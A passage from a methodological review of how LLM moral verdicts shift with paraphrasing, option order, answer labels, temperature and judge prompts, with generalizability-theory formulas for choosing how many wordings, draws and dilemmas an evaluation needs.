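One reason is how close the models' verdicts were to an even split. The same shift in logits changes a verdict rate near 50% much more than one near 0% or 100%. In the main clinical study, the median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the dilemmas, including many that divided the physicians. A modest wording effect would hardly show in answers this consistent.

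It is less clear how close the models in Libert and colleagues' study were to a tie. Six of the nine had rates near 0.5 in the data-policy scenario. The researchers interpret this as the same prompt producing opposite verdicts about half the time. But these rates are averages over paraphrases, so they may also come from firm verdicts that conflict between wordings. Ties can't explain the largest gaps in any case, because moving a rate from 1% to 99% takes a shift of about nine logits. A wording that causes such a shift has probably changed how the model understands the situation.

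Some of the variance between full paraphrases may reflect how the models interpreted their instructions rather than what they judged to be right. The paraphrases reworded the agent's instructions along with the story, and those instructions conflict with other considerations in the scenario. Changing a single verb can turn an instruction that forbids an action into one that only discourages it. Libert and colleagues intended to keep every morally relevant feature the same, but they don't report asking human readers whether the five versions were equally binding. The clinical cases contain no such instructions, and most of each text stayed the same between versions.

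Differences between models explain less. They matter within a scenario; for example, three models always refused to trade illegally. But the largest gaps between paraphrases were in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which come from the same families as two of the three models that were steady on the clinical dilemmas.

Temperature probably contributes as well. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 0.4, Libert and colleagues 0.7, and Chandak and colleagues 1.0. Suppose that a single token decides the verdict and that a new wording changes the probabilities of two verdicts from 60/40 to 40/60 at temperature 1. That 20-point shift would be 28 points at temperature 0.7 and 47 points at 0.4.

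The studies report different scores, which can make the same data look stable or unstable. For example, suppose a test has fifteen dilemmas, each with an original wording and four paraphrases. A model might never change its verdict on fourteen of them, while two paraphrases of the fifteenth reverse the verdict on every draw. The largest gap between wordings would be 100 percentage points, but the flip rate would be only about 3%, because two of the sixty paraphrases changed the answer. Readers could calculate both figures if studies published the verdict rate for every wording. Estimating those rates requires several draws per wording, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva took only one for each edited story.

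## Ordering variance: the position and labels of the options

Option order is easier to deal with than wording, because a study can present two options in both orders and average the results. More options make this harder. For example, the five verdicts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva offered have 120 possible orders.

An order effect has a direction as well as a size, and researchers can estimate both, because a model favours either the option printed first or the one printed last. A variance is a reasonable summary of wording effects, since nobody can predict whether a new paraphrase will make a model more or less lenient. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports an extreme case of an order effect in GPT-3.5. Asked about its political orientation, the model chose "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs when that option came last, and "strongly liberal"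 in 99.3% when the order was reversed.

### Stance and pull from a flip pair

Huang calls two prompts a *flip pair* if they pose the same decision and differ in one feature of the answer format. For option order, let *p*(+) be the rate at which a model answers "permissible" when that option comes first, and *p*(−) the rate when it comes second. For example, a model might have *p*(+) = 0.9 and *p*(−) = 0.3 on Dana's dilemma.

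It helps to put the rates on a scale from −1 (always "not permissible") to +1 (always "permissible"), where a rate *p* becomes 2*p* − 1. The two rates become 0.8 and −0.4. Write *z* for the part that stays the same in both orders and *b* for the part that changes sign when the options change places:

2*p*(+) − 1 = *z* + *b*

2*p*(−) − 1 = *z* − *b*

Half the sum of the two equations gives the symmetric part, *z* = *p*(+) + *p*(−) − 1, which estimates the stance. Half their difference gives *b* = *p*(+) − *p*(−), which estimates the bias toward the first position. In the example, *z* is 0.2, which corresponds to an average verdict rate of 0.6, and *b* is 0.6.

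The model in the earlier worked example had average rates of 0.70 and 0.50 in the two orders, so its *z* is also 0.2, but its *b* is 0.2. The two models have the same stance, but this one has a third of the pull. A researcher who always printed "permissible" first would have reported 0.7 for this model and 0.9 for the other, and wrongly concluded that they differ about Dana.

Any two rates yield a *z* and a *b*. Treating *z* as the model's view with the order effect removed is a further assumption, and no neutral order exists in which to check it.

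Rates must lie between 0 and 1, so the sizes of *z* and *b* can't add up to more than 1. A model with a stance of 0.95 on one dilemma therefore can't show a pull above 0.05 on it, even if it would show a larger pull on a more evenly balanced dilemma.

### Pulls that cancel across dilemmas

Suppose the model with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 also judges a dilemma about lying to a friend, where the pull is in the opposite direction and the rates are 0.3 and 0.9. The stance is 0.2 on both dilemmas and the average pull is zero. Yet the model seems far more lenient about Dana than about the lie when "permissible" comes first, and the reverse when it comes second. A report that order had no effect on average would be correct, but it would omit these large, opposite effects on the two dilemmas.

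In generalizability theory, this model has no order variance and a large dilemma-by-order interaction. A study should therefore report the spread of *b* across dilemmas as well as its mean. Part of that spread is sampling noise. With *n* draws in each order, the noise variance of *b* is [*p*(+)(1 − *p*(+)) + *p*(−)(1 − *p*(−))]/*n*, or 0.006 for rates of 0.9 and 0.3 with 50 draws each.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* shows that averaging can conceal large effects of order. Five models compared violations of seven moral principles, two at a time, in six sets of vignettes that ran from severe to mild. Reversing the order of the two vignettes changed a model's ranking of the principles, or the way its choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. In one set, Grok ranked the same violation worst in one order and second from the bottom in the other.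 This is a strict test, because seven principles make 21 pairs and a choice rate that crosses 50% for a single pair counts as a change. But the study took its rates directly from the models' token probabilities, so sampling noise doesn't explain the changes.

When the researchers averaged over orders and severity levels, four of the five models produced a neat ranking. The four rankings were nearly the same, but they matched none of the individual sets. Some of that mismatch comes from pooling mild and severe violations, which a model might reasonably rank differently. But a user asks about one case in one order, so the averaged ranking is a poor guide to the answer.

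### Saying no to both questions

For a yes/no question, a flip pair reverses what "yes" stands for. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) used this method in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, someone is on an important call while a roommate has a serious problem. One question is whether to leave the call and help, and the other is whether to stay on it instead of helping. Models tended to answer "no" to both.

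On dilemmas modeled on Reddit posts, this *yes-no bias* averaged 4.6 percentage points in people. In the four models tested (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5), it ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. Cheung and colleagues suspect that companies introduce or amplify it when they fine-tune models to behave well as chatbots.

Asking both questions also separates this bias from *omission bias*, a preference for causing harm by not acting rather than by acting. For example, a person may hate a job that helps many people. If they have a strong omission bias, they will say "no" to quitting and "yes" to staying, while if they have a strong yes-no bias, they will say "no" to both. The question about quitting can't distinguish the two biases on its own, because both lead to a "no". The models showed both biases. They chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, and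 99.25% of the time when it required none.

Two "no" answers could have several causes. The model may favour the word "no", or whichever option comes last, which in "answer yes or no" is also "no". It may also tend to reject whatever the question proposes. These causes call for different remedies, and Huang designed a set of experiments to distinguish them.

### Separating word, position, label and verdict

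Huang took the twenty dilemmas from the materials of Cheung and colleagues, nineteen of them word for word. They cover topics such as sacrificing some people to save others, redistribution and assisted dying. Each offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and following the rule. A positive stance means favoring the greater good. The 1.35 million answers came from ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations that differed in how much reasoning the model could do.

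One experiment crossed the verb with the printed order. The model answered "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same course of action, with either "yes or no" or "no or yes" as the options. For a fixed order, *p*(+) is the rate of favoring the greater good when "yes" expresses it, and *p*(−) is the rate when "no" does. The difference *b* then measures the pull towards "yes". When "yes" comes first, that pull includes any preference for the first position, and when "yes" comes second, the same preference works against it:

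*b* with "yes" first = word pull + position pull

*b* with "no" first = word pull − position pull

Half the sum of the two is the word pull, and half the difference is the position pull.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest contrast of any configuration, with a *b* of −0.91 when "yes" came first. This combines a word pull of −0.70 and a position pull of −0.21, both towards "no" in that order. Since *b* is the sum of the "yes" rates for the two verbs, minus 1, a value of −0.91 means that the model said "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Putting "no" first changes *b* to about −0.49, or 74% "no" answers. Huang could decode only 43% of the planned complete sets of answers for this configuration, so the direction is more certain than the exact size.

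In this experiment, "yes" always affirms what the question proposes, so the word pull could still come from the meaning rather than the word. Huang therefore replaced the words with labels such as "A for yes or B for no", and tested all eight combinations of the verb, which letter means yes, and which option comes first. If an affirming answer counts as +1 and a denying answer as −1, four averages over the eight combinations separate four influences.

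| Influence | Average of the answers, with the sign reversed where | A model that scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | the verb is "oppose" | always favors the greater good |
| Label pull | B means yes | always answers A |
| Position pull | the "yes" option comes second | always picks the first option |
| Verdict attachment | (no reversal) | always affirms, whatever the question |

Every combination of features occurs equally often, so each influence can be measured separately. A model that always answers A affirms in half the cells and denies in the other half, so its label pull is 1 and every other influence is 0.

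The table below gives both sets of results for some of the configurations.

| Configuration | *b* with "yes" first | Word pull | Position pull | Verdict attachment (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
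| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

With A/B labels, Luna's verdict attachment was +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58). It affirmed in about 71% of answers, whereas a model that treated "approve" and "oppose" as opposites would affirm in exactly half. An evaluator who asked Luna both questions and compared the answers would miss this, because its *b* of −0.08 is indistinguishable from zero. The attachment appeared with all five pairs of labels that Huang tested this way and at every reasoning setting, though it fell to +0.22 at high reasoning effort.

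Huang's interpretation that checks based on flipped yes/no questions can't detect this attachment needs qualifying. In the yes/no experiment, "yes" always affirms, so the word pull is the average tendency to affirm, and Luna's value of −0.03 means that it affirmed about half the time. Either a pull towards the word "no" cancelled the attachment, or the attachment arises only when the model has to translate its answer into a label. The results with words as labels favor the second explanation. Luna's label pull was only +0.02 with the Chinese words for yes and no, and +0.29, towards "I do", with "I do" and "I do not". Neither result suggests a pull towards negative words.

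The attachment also depends on how the researcher reverses the question. Huang repeated the experiment on three configurations, asking directly about each of the two courses of action instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero, and a word pull of −0.29 towards "no" appeared. Sonnet 4.5's word pull grew from −0.70 to −0.85. These effects therefore depend on both the model and the form of the question, so an evaluator has to measure them using the form that the study uses.

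Position effects can also vary with the labels and over time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning leaned towards the last option with yes/no answers (−0.13) and towards the first with plus and minus signs as labels (+0.13). Its order effect shrank over seven weeks under an unchanged model name. In other moral tests, Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

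Reasoning reduced some of these effects. With a reasoning budget, Sonnet 4.5's contrast shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the position pull but left the word pull in place. A reasoning setting does not guarantee that the model reasons, since Sonnet 5 at low effort did no reasoning on 99.1% of requests.

All of these estimates generalize from at most eighteen dilemmas, since some models refused the two about veterinary care. Sonnet 4.5's result with A/B labels rests on only eleven. Huang's simulations suggest that the nominal 95% intervals contain the true value only about 90% of the time. This shortfall hardly matters for Sonnet 4.5's word pull or Luna's attachment, but it does matter for effects near zero. Of the 23 configurations, 20 still showed at least one pull larger than 0.05 after a correction for the number of comparisons.

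### When a small effect means robustness

A pull near zero may mean that a model is insensitive to the answer format, or only that it strongly favors one answer to each dilemma in the test. To distinguish these, a researcher needs to measure how strongly the model favors one answer to each dilemma, using something other than the yes/no answers under examination.

Huang had the model rate how acceptable each course of action was, in 24 variants that combined two numerical scales, both directions of the scale, three wordings ("acceptable", "right", "should") and the two courses of action. Huang rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the average rating of the rule-following course from that of the greater-good course to get a stance *θ* between −1 and 1. Format also affected the ratings, but much less than it affected the yes/no answers. The spread across equivalent versions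 was between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the configuration, while the yes/no contrast reached 0.91.

The ruler makes it possible to fit a curve with two parameters for each configuration:

*p*(+) = σ((*θ* + *m*)/*s*)

*p*(−) = σ((*θ* − *m*)/*s*)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The *susceptibility* *m* is how far the answer format shifts the model along the ruler. The *decisiveness* *s* is the width of the transition between the two verdicts, so a smaller *s* means a more decisive model. Decisiveness is distinct from temperature, since *s* ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though every answer was sampled at temperature 1.

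A model with *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.2 has rates of σ(2.2) = 0.90 and σ(−0.8) = 0.31 on a fairly close dilemma with *θ* = 0.14. These are almost the pair that opened this discussion, and *b* is 0.59. On a dilemma with *θ* = 0.9, the model's rates are σ(6) = 0.998 and σ(3) = 0.953, so *b* is only 0.045. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but a test made up of dilemmas like the second would make it look barely susceptible.

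Three configurations with small average effects illustrate the difference:

- GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a pull had every opportunity to show. Its estimated *m* for the answer word was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.09. That is good evidence of robustness but not proof, since a shift of −0.12 would still matter on a close dilemma.
- Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. The fit attributes its small average effect to two sizable pulls in opposite directions, towards the word "no" and towards the first option.
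- Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had an *s* of 0.03. It switched so abruptly from one verdict to the other that the data say little about its susceptibility.

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, a study of models as judges of arguments, found the same pattern around ties. A 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-4 compared pairs of arguments in both orders. Its preference flipped with the order in 16.6% of pairs that human raters found nearly equal, and in 2.6% of pairs where the raters strongly preferred one argument.

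The fit assumes one value of *m* for all dilemmas, so it can't represent a model whose pull favors "permissible" for Dana and "not permissible" for the lie. Huang tested the fit's predictions on ten new dilemmas with Claude Haiku 4.5. On the scale of *b*, the predicted averages were close to the observed ones, at −0.44 against −0.49 for the word pull and −0.37 against −0.32 for the position pull. For individual dilemmas, the predictions correlated only weakly with the results, at 0.20 and 0.39. For the position pull, reusing the average from the original dilemmas would have done better. So the fit is useful for judging whether a small average can be trusted, but not yet for correcting the verdict on a particular dilemma.

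### Fewer flips after training

Many studies report only how often a verdict changes when the options change places. If the researcher takes one draw in each order, the chance of a change is *p*(+)(1 − *p*(−)) + *p*(−)(1 − *p*(+)). In terms of stance and pull, this equals

chance of a flip = (1 − *z*² + *b*²)/2

If a model picks an option 90% of the time in one order and 30% of the time in the other, its answers to the two orders will differ 66% of the time. A model that picks the option 60% of the time in both orders would still flip 48% of the time, from sampling alone. A flip rate can therefore fall because the order affects the model less or because the model favors one option more strongly.

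In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a small Gemma-4 model on dilemmas from classic novels, which cut the flip rate on ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios from 14.3% to 6.6%. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma, then judged all 28 pairs of them in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

The formula shows that the flip rate could have fallen without any change in the order effect. A model with no order effect would flip 14.3% of the time if it were split 92/8 on every scenario, and 6.6% of the time if it were split 97/3. The training did make the model more decided, since the share of hedged replies to people seeking advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Sampling several answers in each order would show how much of the improvement came from a weaker order effect.

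Other results from the study suggest that training didn't make the model less sensitive to order in general. When the model judged other people's arguments, its preference flipped with the order in about 30% of pairs before training and 38.5% after. A lower flip rate is also easy to get without training. Four targeted worked examples in the prompt reduced the untrained model's flips to 2.1%, and even four arbitrary examples reduced them to 4.3%. But with the targeted examples, the model labelled 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5.

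### Answers without a binary code

If "yes", "A" and the first position all bias the verdict, one remedy is to remove them. In Huang's free-text condition, the model had to state in its own words the single course of action it would take, without a yes, a no or a letter. A second model then read each answer and recorded which course the first model chose, or that it made no clear choice.

Models could hedge but rarely did. Judges from two model families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, which came from 21 of the 23 configurations. In those 22,471 answers, the judges always agreed on which course the model had chosen. Swapping the order of the options in the judge's own prompt changed none of 2,257 recorded decisions. The judges disagreed only about whether an answer amounted to a decision, which was also hard to determine in a human check of 120 difficult cases.

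Huang compared the free-text stances with the graded ruler, dilemma by dilemma. The correlation had a median of 0.87 across configurations, and it was also 0.87 between free text and the stance *z* from the binary questions with the pulls averaged out. So the three methods largely agree on which dilemmas a model is more willing to break a rule for. But the correlation would be the same if a model were 20 points more willing to break rules in free text than in its ratings on every dilemma, so the agreement supports relative claims about a model's stances better than it supports any particular verdict rate.

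With free-text answers, the reading model's errors also affect the results. If it records the wrong verdict for a random 5% of answers, true rates of 0.9 and 0.3 appear as 0.86 and 0.32, so *z* falls from 0.20 to 0.18 and *b* from 0.60 to 0.54. An error rate of *e* multiplies both by 1 − 2*e*. Random errors therefore make the tested model look more evenly split than it is, and errors that favor one verdict shift the tested model's apparent stance.

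Such errors can depend on the reading model's instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models grade dialogues, answers and summaries using an original prompt and four paraphrases of it. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Five runs of an unchanged prompt at near-zero temperature had a kappa of 0.89, while the paraphrases averaged 0.40. Human annotators using the same paraphrases had a kappa of 0.80. Sampling reduced agreement about as much as rewording did, with repeated runs of one prompt at temperature 0.7 having a kappa of 0.39.

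Those tasks asked for opinions about quality, such as whether a reply was interesting, and agreement was higher where the criteria were more concrete. Huang's figures show that recording a plainly stated decision is easier still. Free-form advice that never quite states a verdict is closer to what Subasic and colleagues tested. With such advice, a researcher who uses one reading prompt repeats the same misreadings across all the answers, and sampling more answers from the model under study won't average them out. Running several paraphrases of the reading prompt on a sample of the answers would show how much the prompt's wording affects the recorded verdicts.

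## How many wordings and how many samples are enough

Extra wordings and draws take time and money, so a researcher has to decide how many of each to collect. Generalizability theory divides this decision into two stages. A *G study* (generalizability study) estimates the variance components from a first set of answers. A *D study* (decision study) uses those components to predict how precise another design would be before anyone runs it.

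### Projecting the error for one dilemma

Suppose a researcher samples *K* wordings of Dana's dilemma and takes *n* draws from each, half of them in each option order. Every wording's average then includes both orders equally, so option order adds no error to the stance. Two sources of error remain:

error variance = wording variance/*K* + draw variance/(*K* × *n*)

The standard error is the square root of this. In the worked example with 400 answers, the wording variance was 0.031 (0.0312 before rounding) and the draw variance was 0.205. With those components, the formula gives:

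| Wordings | Draws per wording | Draws in all | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.091 |
| 4 | no limit | no limit | 0.088 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.082 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 0.046 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 0.026 |

The first row is the original study. Sending its eight prompts again forever would only lower the standard error from 0.091 to 0.088, because the wording term, 0.0312/4, doesn't contain *n*. Twenty wordings with one draw in each order do better with a tenth of the answers. (If the researcher only wants the average over the four wordings in the study, the wording term disappears, and 400 draws give a standard error of 0.023.)

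The number of wordings needed depends on the claim. The model's stance of 0.60, with a standard error of 0.091, is about one standard error from an even split, which is weak evidence that the model leans either way. With a standard error of 0.05, it would be two standard errors away. The next table inverts the formula to give the number of wordings needed for a chosen standard error, with the total draws in brackets.

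| Standard error wanted | 2 draws per wording | 10 draws per wording | 100 draws per wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 14 (28) | 6 (60) | 4 (400) |
| 0.05 | 54 (108) | 21 (210) | 14 (1,400) |
| 0.02 | 335 (670) | 130 (1,300) | 84 (8,400) |

With fewer than 13 wordings, no number of draws brings the standard error down to 0.05.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the same kind of limit in benchmarks where one language model judges the answers of others. Some judges favor certain systems, and scoring more answers with the same judge doesn't average that out. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, the generalizability coefficient for a single judge levels off at 0.60 for judges from the study's full panel of nine and at 0.798 for judges from the panel's six current models. Reaching the conventional target of 0.8 took 25 judges in the first case and five in the second.

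Changing the protocol helped more than adding judges. When the judges compared two answers instead of scoring each one alone, the limit rose to 0.986 and one judge was enough. A moral study could likewise look for a form of question that is less sensitive to wording, although the new form may measure a different judgment.

### When a wording costs more than a draw

If the supply of wordings were unlimited, the best design would sample each one as few times as possible. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for its own estimator, showing that one response per prompt gives the smallest variance when the total number of responses is fixed. For a moral verdict with two option orders, that means one draw per wording in each order.

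But wordings are rarely free, because someone has to check that each one still poses the same dilemma. Let a checked wording cost *c* times as much as a draw. A study with *K* wordings and *n* draws each then costs *K*(*c* + *n*), measured in draws. With a fixed budget *B*, the researcher can afford *K* = *B*/(*c* + *n*) wordings. Putting this into the formula gives

error variance = (wording variance + draw variance/*n*) × (*c* + *n*)/*B*

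Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on *n*. One is the wording variance times *n*, which grows with *n*, and the other is the draw variance times *c*/*n*, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at

best *n* = square root of (*c* × draw variance/wording variance)

If a checked wording costs as much as 100 draws, the best number of draws per wording is *n* = √(100 × 0.205/0.0312), or about 26. The budget affects how many wordings the researcher can afford, but not how many draws each should get.

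The number of draws per wording does not have to match the rule exactly. With a budget worth 2,520 draws, 26 draws per wording allows 20 wordings and a standard error of 0.044. Ten draws per wording would give about 0.048, and fifty about 0.046. Two would give 0.074, because the researcher would use most of the budget to check wordings and then sample each one only twice. This leeway helps because the wording variance is usually the least certain number in the calculation. If the true value were twice the estimate, the best *n* would only fall from 26 to 18.

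### When repeats are still necessary

The cost rule requires separate estimates of the wording and draw variances, so the data must include repeated runs under the same conditions. For this reason, Anand ran every combination of system, item and judge three times.

Estimating the wording variance also requires a different design from estimating the stance. By Shavelson and Webb's formula for the error of a variance component, a researcher with 400 draws estimates the wording variance most precisely by taking about eight from each of 50 wordings. The standard error is then 0.012, compared with 0.027 for the original four wordings with 100 draws each.

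*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) separates two kinds of sampling noise, linear and quadratic, that explain the difference. For a fixed total number of calls, linear noise stays the same however the researcher divides the calls between items and repeats, while quadratic noise falls with more repeats per item. An average of verdicts contains only linear noise, but an estimate of the wording variance contains both kinds because it squares the differences between noisy rates.

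Repeats are also necessary when a study measures the spread between them. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how steady models' moral ratings were within a persona. Each model answered 30 moral questions as each of 100 personas, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. If the researchers had needed only the average rating, it would have been better to use most of those requests for new questions.

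Repeated samples only help if the model generates a new response each time. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models at first stored responses and returned them again, so 99.8% of the repeats were copies. The noise component came out as zero, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand discovered the problem because the study had logged the identifier of every response.

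### Spreading the effort over many dilemmas

A claim about how lenient a model is in general needs many dilemmas, and the dilemmas add a source of error. If each of *I* dilemmas has its own *K* paraphrases, with *n* draws each, the error variance of the overall average is

dilemma variance/*I* + wording variance/(*I* × *K*) + draw variance/(*I* × *K* × *n*)

The number of dilemmas divides all three terms, so adding dilemmas often helps most. Suppose the variance in stance between dilemmas is 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20 percentage points), and the researcher can take 400 draws, two per wording. The standard error is 0.068 with 10 dilemmas and 20 wordings of each, 0.033 with 100 dilemmas and two wordings of each, and 0.029 with 200 dilemmas and one wording of each.

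The last design is far too imprecise to measure the stance on Dana's dilemma, because with one wording and two draws the stance on a single dilemma has a standard error of 0.37. The researcher must therefore first decide whether to report an average across dilemmas or a verdict rate for each one.

Adding dilemmas doesn't reduce the error from a wording that all of them share. Suppose every story ends with "Was this morally permissible?", and such closing questions differ in how lenient they make the model, with a variance of 0.01. A study with one closing question then has a standard error of at least 0.10, even with a million dilemmas. Dividing the dilemmas among several closing questions removes most of this error without requiring more draws.

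When the dilemmas are a fixed list, such as a benchmark, the formula in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* multiplies the item variance by the share of the list that the researcher left out, so this term is zero when the study covers the whole list. The researcher must still decide how to divide the samples among the dilemmas. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, proposes a method that the statistician Jerzy Neyman devised for surveys. Each question gets samples in proportion to the standard deviation of its answers across rewordings, so a dilemma with a standard deviation of 0.4 would get four times as many as one with 0.1.

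Since nobody knows these standard deviations in advance, the procedure first takes a small equal sample from every question and then divides the remaining draws according to the results. If it is applied literally to yes/no verdicts, a dilemma with identical answers in the first round has an estimated standard deviation of zero and gets no more draws. A few identical answers are only weak evidence of stability, so every dilemma should get some draws in the second round.

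### What Messing's projections found

Messing applied the same approach to pipelines in which language models answer test questions or grade answers. The statistical model treats each score as the overall mean plus the effects of the item, the prompt variant, the temperature and the model, their two-way interactions, a remainder for each cell, and the noise between repeats. To project the error of a new design, one divides each component by the number of levels it averages over. Leaving out temperature, with *N* items, *V* prompt variants, *M* judges and *R* repeats, the projected variance is the sum of these terms:

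| Component | Divided by |
|---|---|
| Items | *N* |
| Prompt variants | *V* |
| Judges | *M* |
| Item × prompt | *N* × *V* |
| Item × judge | *N* × *M* |
| Prompt × judge | *V* × *M* |
| Remainder for each cell | *N* × *V* × *M* |
| Noise between repeats | *N* × *V* × *M* × *R* |

The number of repeats appears only in the last term, which is also divided by every other count in the design, so adding repeats usually improves an average very little.

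The safety application used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark for harmful responses. Four models gave 141 responses and three refusals, and three judge models rated each response as safe or unsafe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, items for 20.8%, the item-by-judge interaction for 16.7% and the prompt-by-judge interaction for 12.4%. So prompt wording had almost no general effect, but it did change how individual judges rated. Three judges are few for estimating a variance, though the terms involving judges still made up 68% to 83% of the total when Messing left out any one judge.

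Messing then projected the standard error and cost of 360 designs. Compared with one prompt and one judge, three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the starting design but cut the standard error by only a further 5%. At a fixed budget, using fewer items and more judges lowered the standard error by 9%.

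The second application was MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, where the answer key makes it possible to check the projections. Here differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants. Messing compared three ways to spend the same number of calls:

- Asking each question three times with one prompt had between 1.6 and 2.4 times the error of the design that followed the projections.
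- Asking each question once, with as many questions as possible, worked well until all 200 questions were in use. After that, the error stopped falling.
- Following the projections meant adding questions first and prompt variants once the questions ran out. At large budgets this had about half the error of the second method.

A study with a fixed list of dilemmas has no new questions to add, like the second method after its questions run out, so the natural next step is to add new wordings.

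In the third application, Messing compared judges' ratings with people's votes in 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers. Nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time. Coverage stayed at or above 95% for intervals that included the variance from judges and prompts. These intervals were somewhat wider than the test required, because they allowed for new judges and prompts while the target was the average over those in the study.

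Messing's percentages can't be assumed to hold for moral verdicts. In Huang's moral ratings, the form of the question mattered far more than repetition. Of the variance due to form, the framing of the question contributed 44.6%, the direction of the rating scale 19.9% and the interaction of the two 25.3%, while the choice of numerical scale contributed only 2% to 3%. A study like Huang's should therefore use more framings, each with both scale directions, and doesn't need a third numerical scale. A study like Messing's safety study should use more judges. Researchers can find out which case applies only by running a pilot. In one of Messing's checks, a small pilot led to the same qualitative recommendations as a run eight times its size.

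### Fixed numbers from multi-prompt evaluation

Many researchers would rather have a standard number of prompts than a formula. Published studies do contain such numbers, but they count different things.

The call to evaluate models on many prompts goes back to *State of What Art?* by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), who tested 20 models on 39 tasks. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase the instructions for 25 of the tasks and checked the paraphrases by hand. About 90% were valid on one benchmark and 84% on another, which left an average of 240 and 175 valid paraphrases per task, respectively. These averages don't measure how many wordings an estimate needs.

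For OpenAI's models, which were expensive to run, Mizrahi and colleagues went through each full test 20 times, choosing a random paraphrase of every question each time. Since the paraphrases change from question to question, even one pass covers many wordings. This design is close to the best one when wordings are already available.

They also found that removing the invalid paraphrases hardly changed the ranking of models, and suggested that researchers could skip the manual check. Adding a wording would then take almost no work, and the best *n* would fall to its minimum. But skipping the check is risky for moral dilemmas, because a paraphrase that drops Dana's promise changes the dilemma and therefore the stance. The ranking is less affected in word puzzles because an invalid paraphrase mostly lowers every model's score.

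Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduced the computation needed further with a method called PromptEval. It estimates how a model's accuracy varies across 100 prompt templates on MMLU, using only as many answers as running the full test with two templates. Each template is tried on a few questions, with the trials spread about evenly across templates and across questions. A logistic model then fills in the missing combinations. In its simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal a number for the template minus a number for the question's difficulty. On three benchmarks, 200 answers, each to one question under one template, were often enough to estimate the median accuracy across templates. Estimating the accuracy of the best and worst templates took more.

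In the simplest model, template and question don't interact, so a template that helps on one question helps on all of them. For moral verdicts, this assumption would rule out in advance any interaction between dilemma and wording. The balanced way of choosing combinations is useful even without it.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, give a rule for how many times to run a whole test. The researcher runs the test 64 times, calculates the standard deviation *s* of the scores, and continues until the number of runs exceeds (*z* × *s*/margin)², where *z* depends on the confidence level. For a margin of one percentage point at 90% confidence, four reasoning models needed between 73 and 116 runs on a mathematics contest with 30 questions, and between 14 and 28 on a science test with 198. A moral study can use the same rule if it counts wordings instead of runs and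 calculates *s* as the standard deviation of the wordings' average scores. If the study only repeats one prompt, the rule makes the estimate precise for that prompt but not for other wordings.

In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) measured how much the responses of eleven models changed when a question became, for example, more polite, longer or oddly punctuated. To choose a sample size, they repeatedly drew between 4 and 128 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and found that five of their six measures leveled off by 16 questions. This is the number most likely to mislead, because it counts base questions, each with a large set of variants, so it doesn't support using 16 wordings of one dilemma.

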